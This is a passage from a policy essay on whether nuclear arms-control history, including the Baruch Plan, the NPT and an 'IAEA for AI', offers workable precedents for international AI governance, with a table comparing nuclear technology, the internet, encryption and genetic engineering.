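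A simpler explanation is that the treaty required the superpowers to give up very little, whereas the Baruch Plan would have made the Soviet Union abandon its bomb project while the Americans still knew how to build a bomb. Two cases are too few to tell whether mutual vulnerability or the smaller sacrifice mattered more, and the two explanations predict different things about AI. If vulnerability was essential, the United States and China will agree only once each fears the other's AI. If the smaller sacrifice was decisive, they might agree sooner on rules that mainly restrict everyone else. Under either explanation, China would reject a plan that stopped its progress and preserved an American lead. This is the best-supported lesson of the two cases, because the Soviet Union's reason for refusing clearly applies to AI.

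The success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would be harder to repeat with AI. Countries that joined gave up a weapon but could still have nuclear power, whereas countries that gave up advanced AI would lose a technology with uses across their economies or depend on others for it. Vermeer suggests that an "IAEA for AI" would have to assure these countries that they would get the benefits of AI without building it themselves. The United States and China would have to give up a lot to keep that promise if AI became as valuable as its developers expect.

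AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, but this is weaker evidence against a treaty than it first appears. Many writers also think that a treaty needs a shared fear of disaster, and Horowitz and Kahn attribute the nuclear system to a unique consensus that followed the bomb's use. But the Baruch Plan failed while Hiroshima was a recent memory, so the shock was not enough by itself. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calls it too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people involved doubted that anyone could stop it, and creating the IAEA took over a decade. A similar delay could be too long for a technology that changes within months.

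Röhrlich also questions the claim that nuclear technology is easier to govern because its peaceful and dangerous uses are clearly separate. Most proliferation crises, she writes, were disputes about where to draw the line between them. States had to negotiate that line, and they adopted the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. Negotiators on AI would also have to agree on what to inspect. According to Hatz, Baker argued in a 2023 study that verifying an AI agreement might be no harder than problems inspectors have already solved for nuclear weapons, provided that governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance.

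### Which precedent fits depends on the AI

Vermeer compares AI with four earlier technologies and asks which of their features made each one easier or harder to govern.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expensive or difficult to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
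| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, he lists genetic engineering as having no military use because he is describing policy at the time of the Asilomar conference, but that leaves out the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme.

He derives three scenarios from this comparison. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical goods that governments can monitor, parts of the nuclear system may suit it. If the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, he suggests working through trusted scientific institutions, as biologists did. He warns against copying American policy on encryption, where export controls set security against commerce and failed to stop software from spreading. The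 biologists' approach also has limits. He points out that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments had little effect, even on many of the people who signed it.

A government therefore has to forecast AI's danger, cost and dependence on specialized chips before it can choose a precedent. Nuclear history can't supply that forecast, and Horowitz and Kahn disagree with supporters of an IAEA for AI in large part because the two sides' forecasts differ.

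In late 2026, AI fits parts of two scenarios. Training the best models takes enormous numbers of chips, as in the nuclear scenario. But within months anyone can download a model that is about as good, and running it takes far less computing than training it did. Chip controls might delay the first developer of a dangerous capability, but they would do much less to stop people from using it once someone had released the weights.
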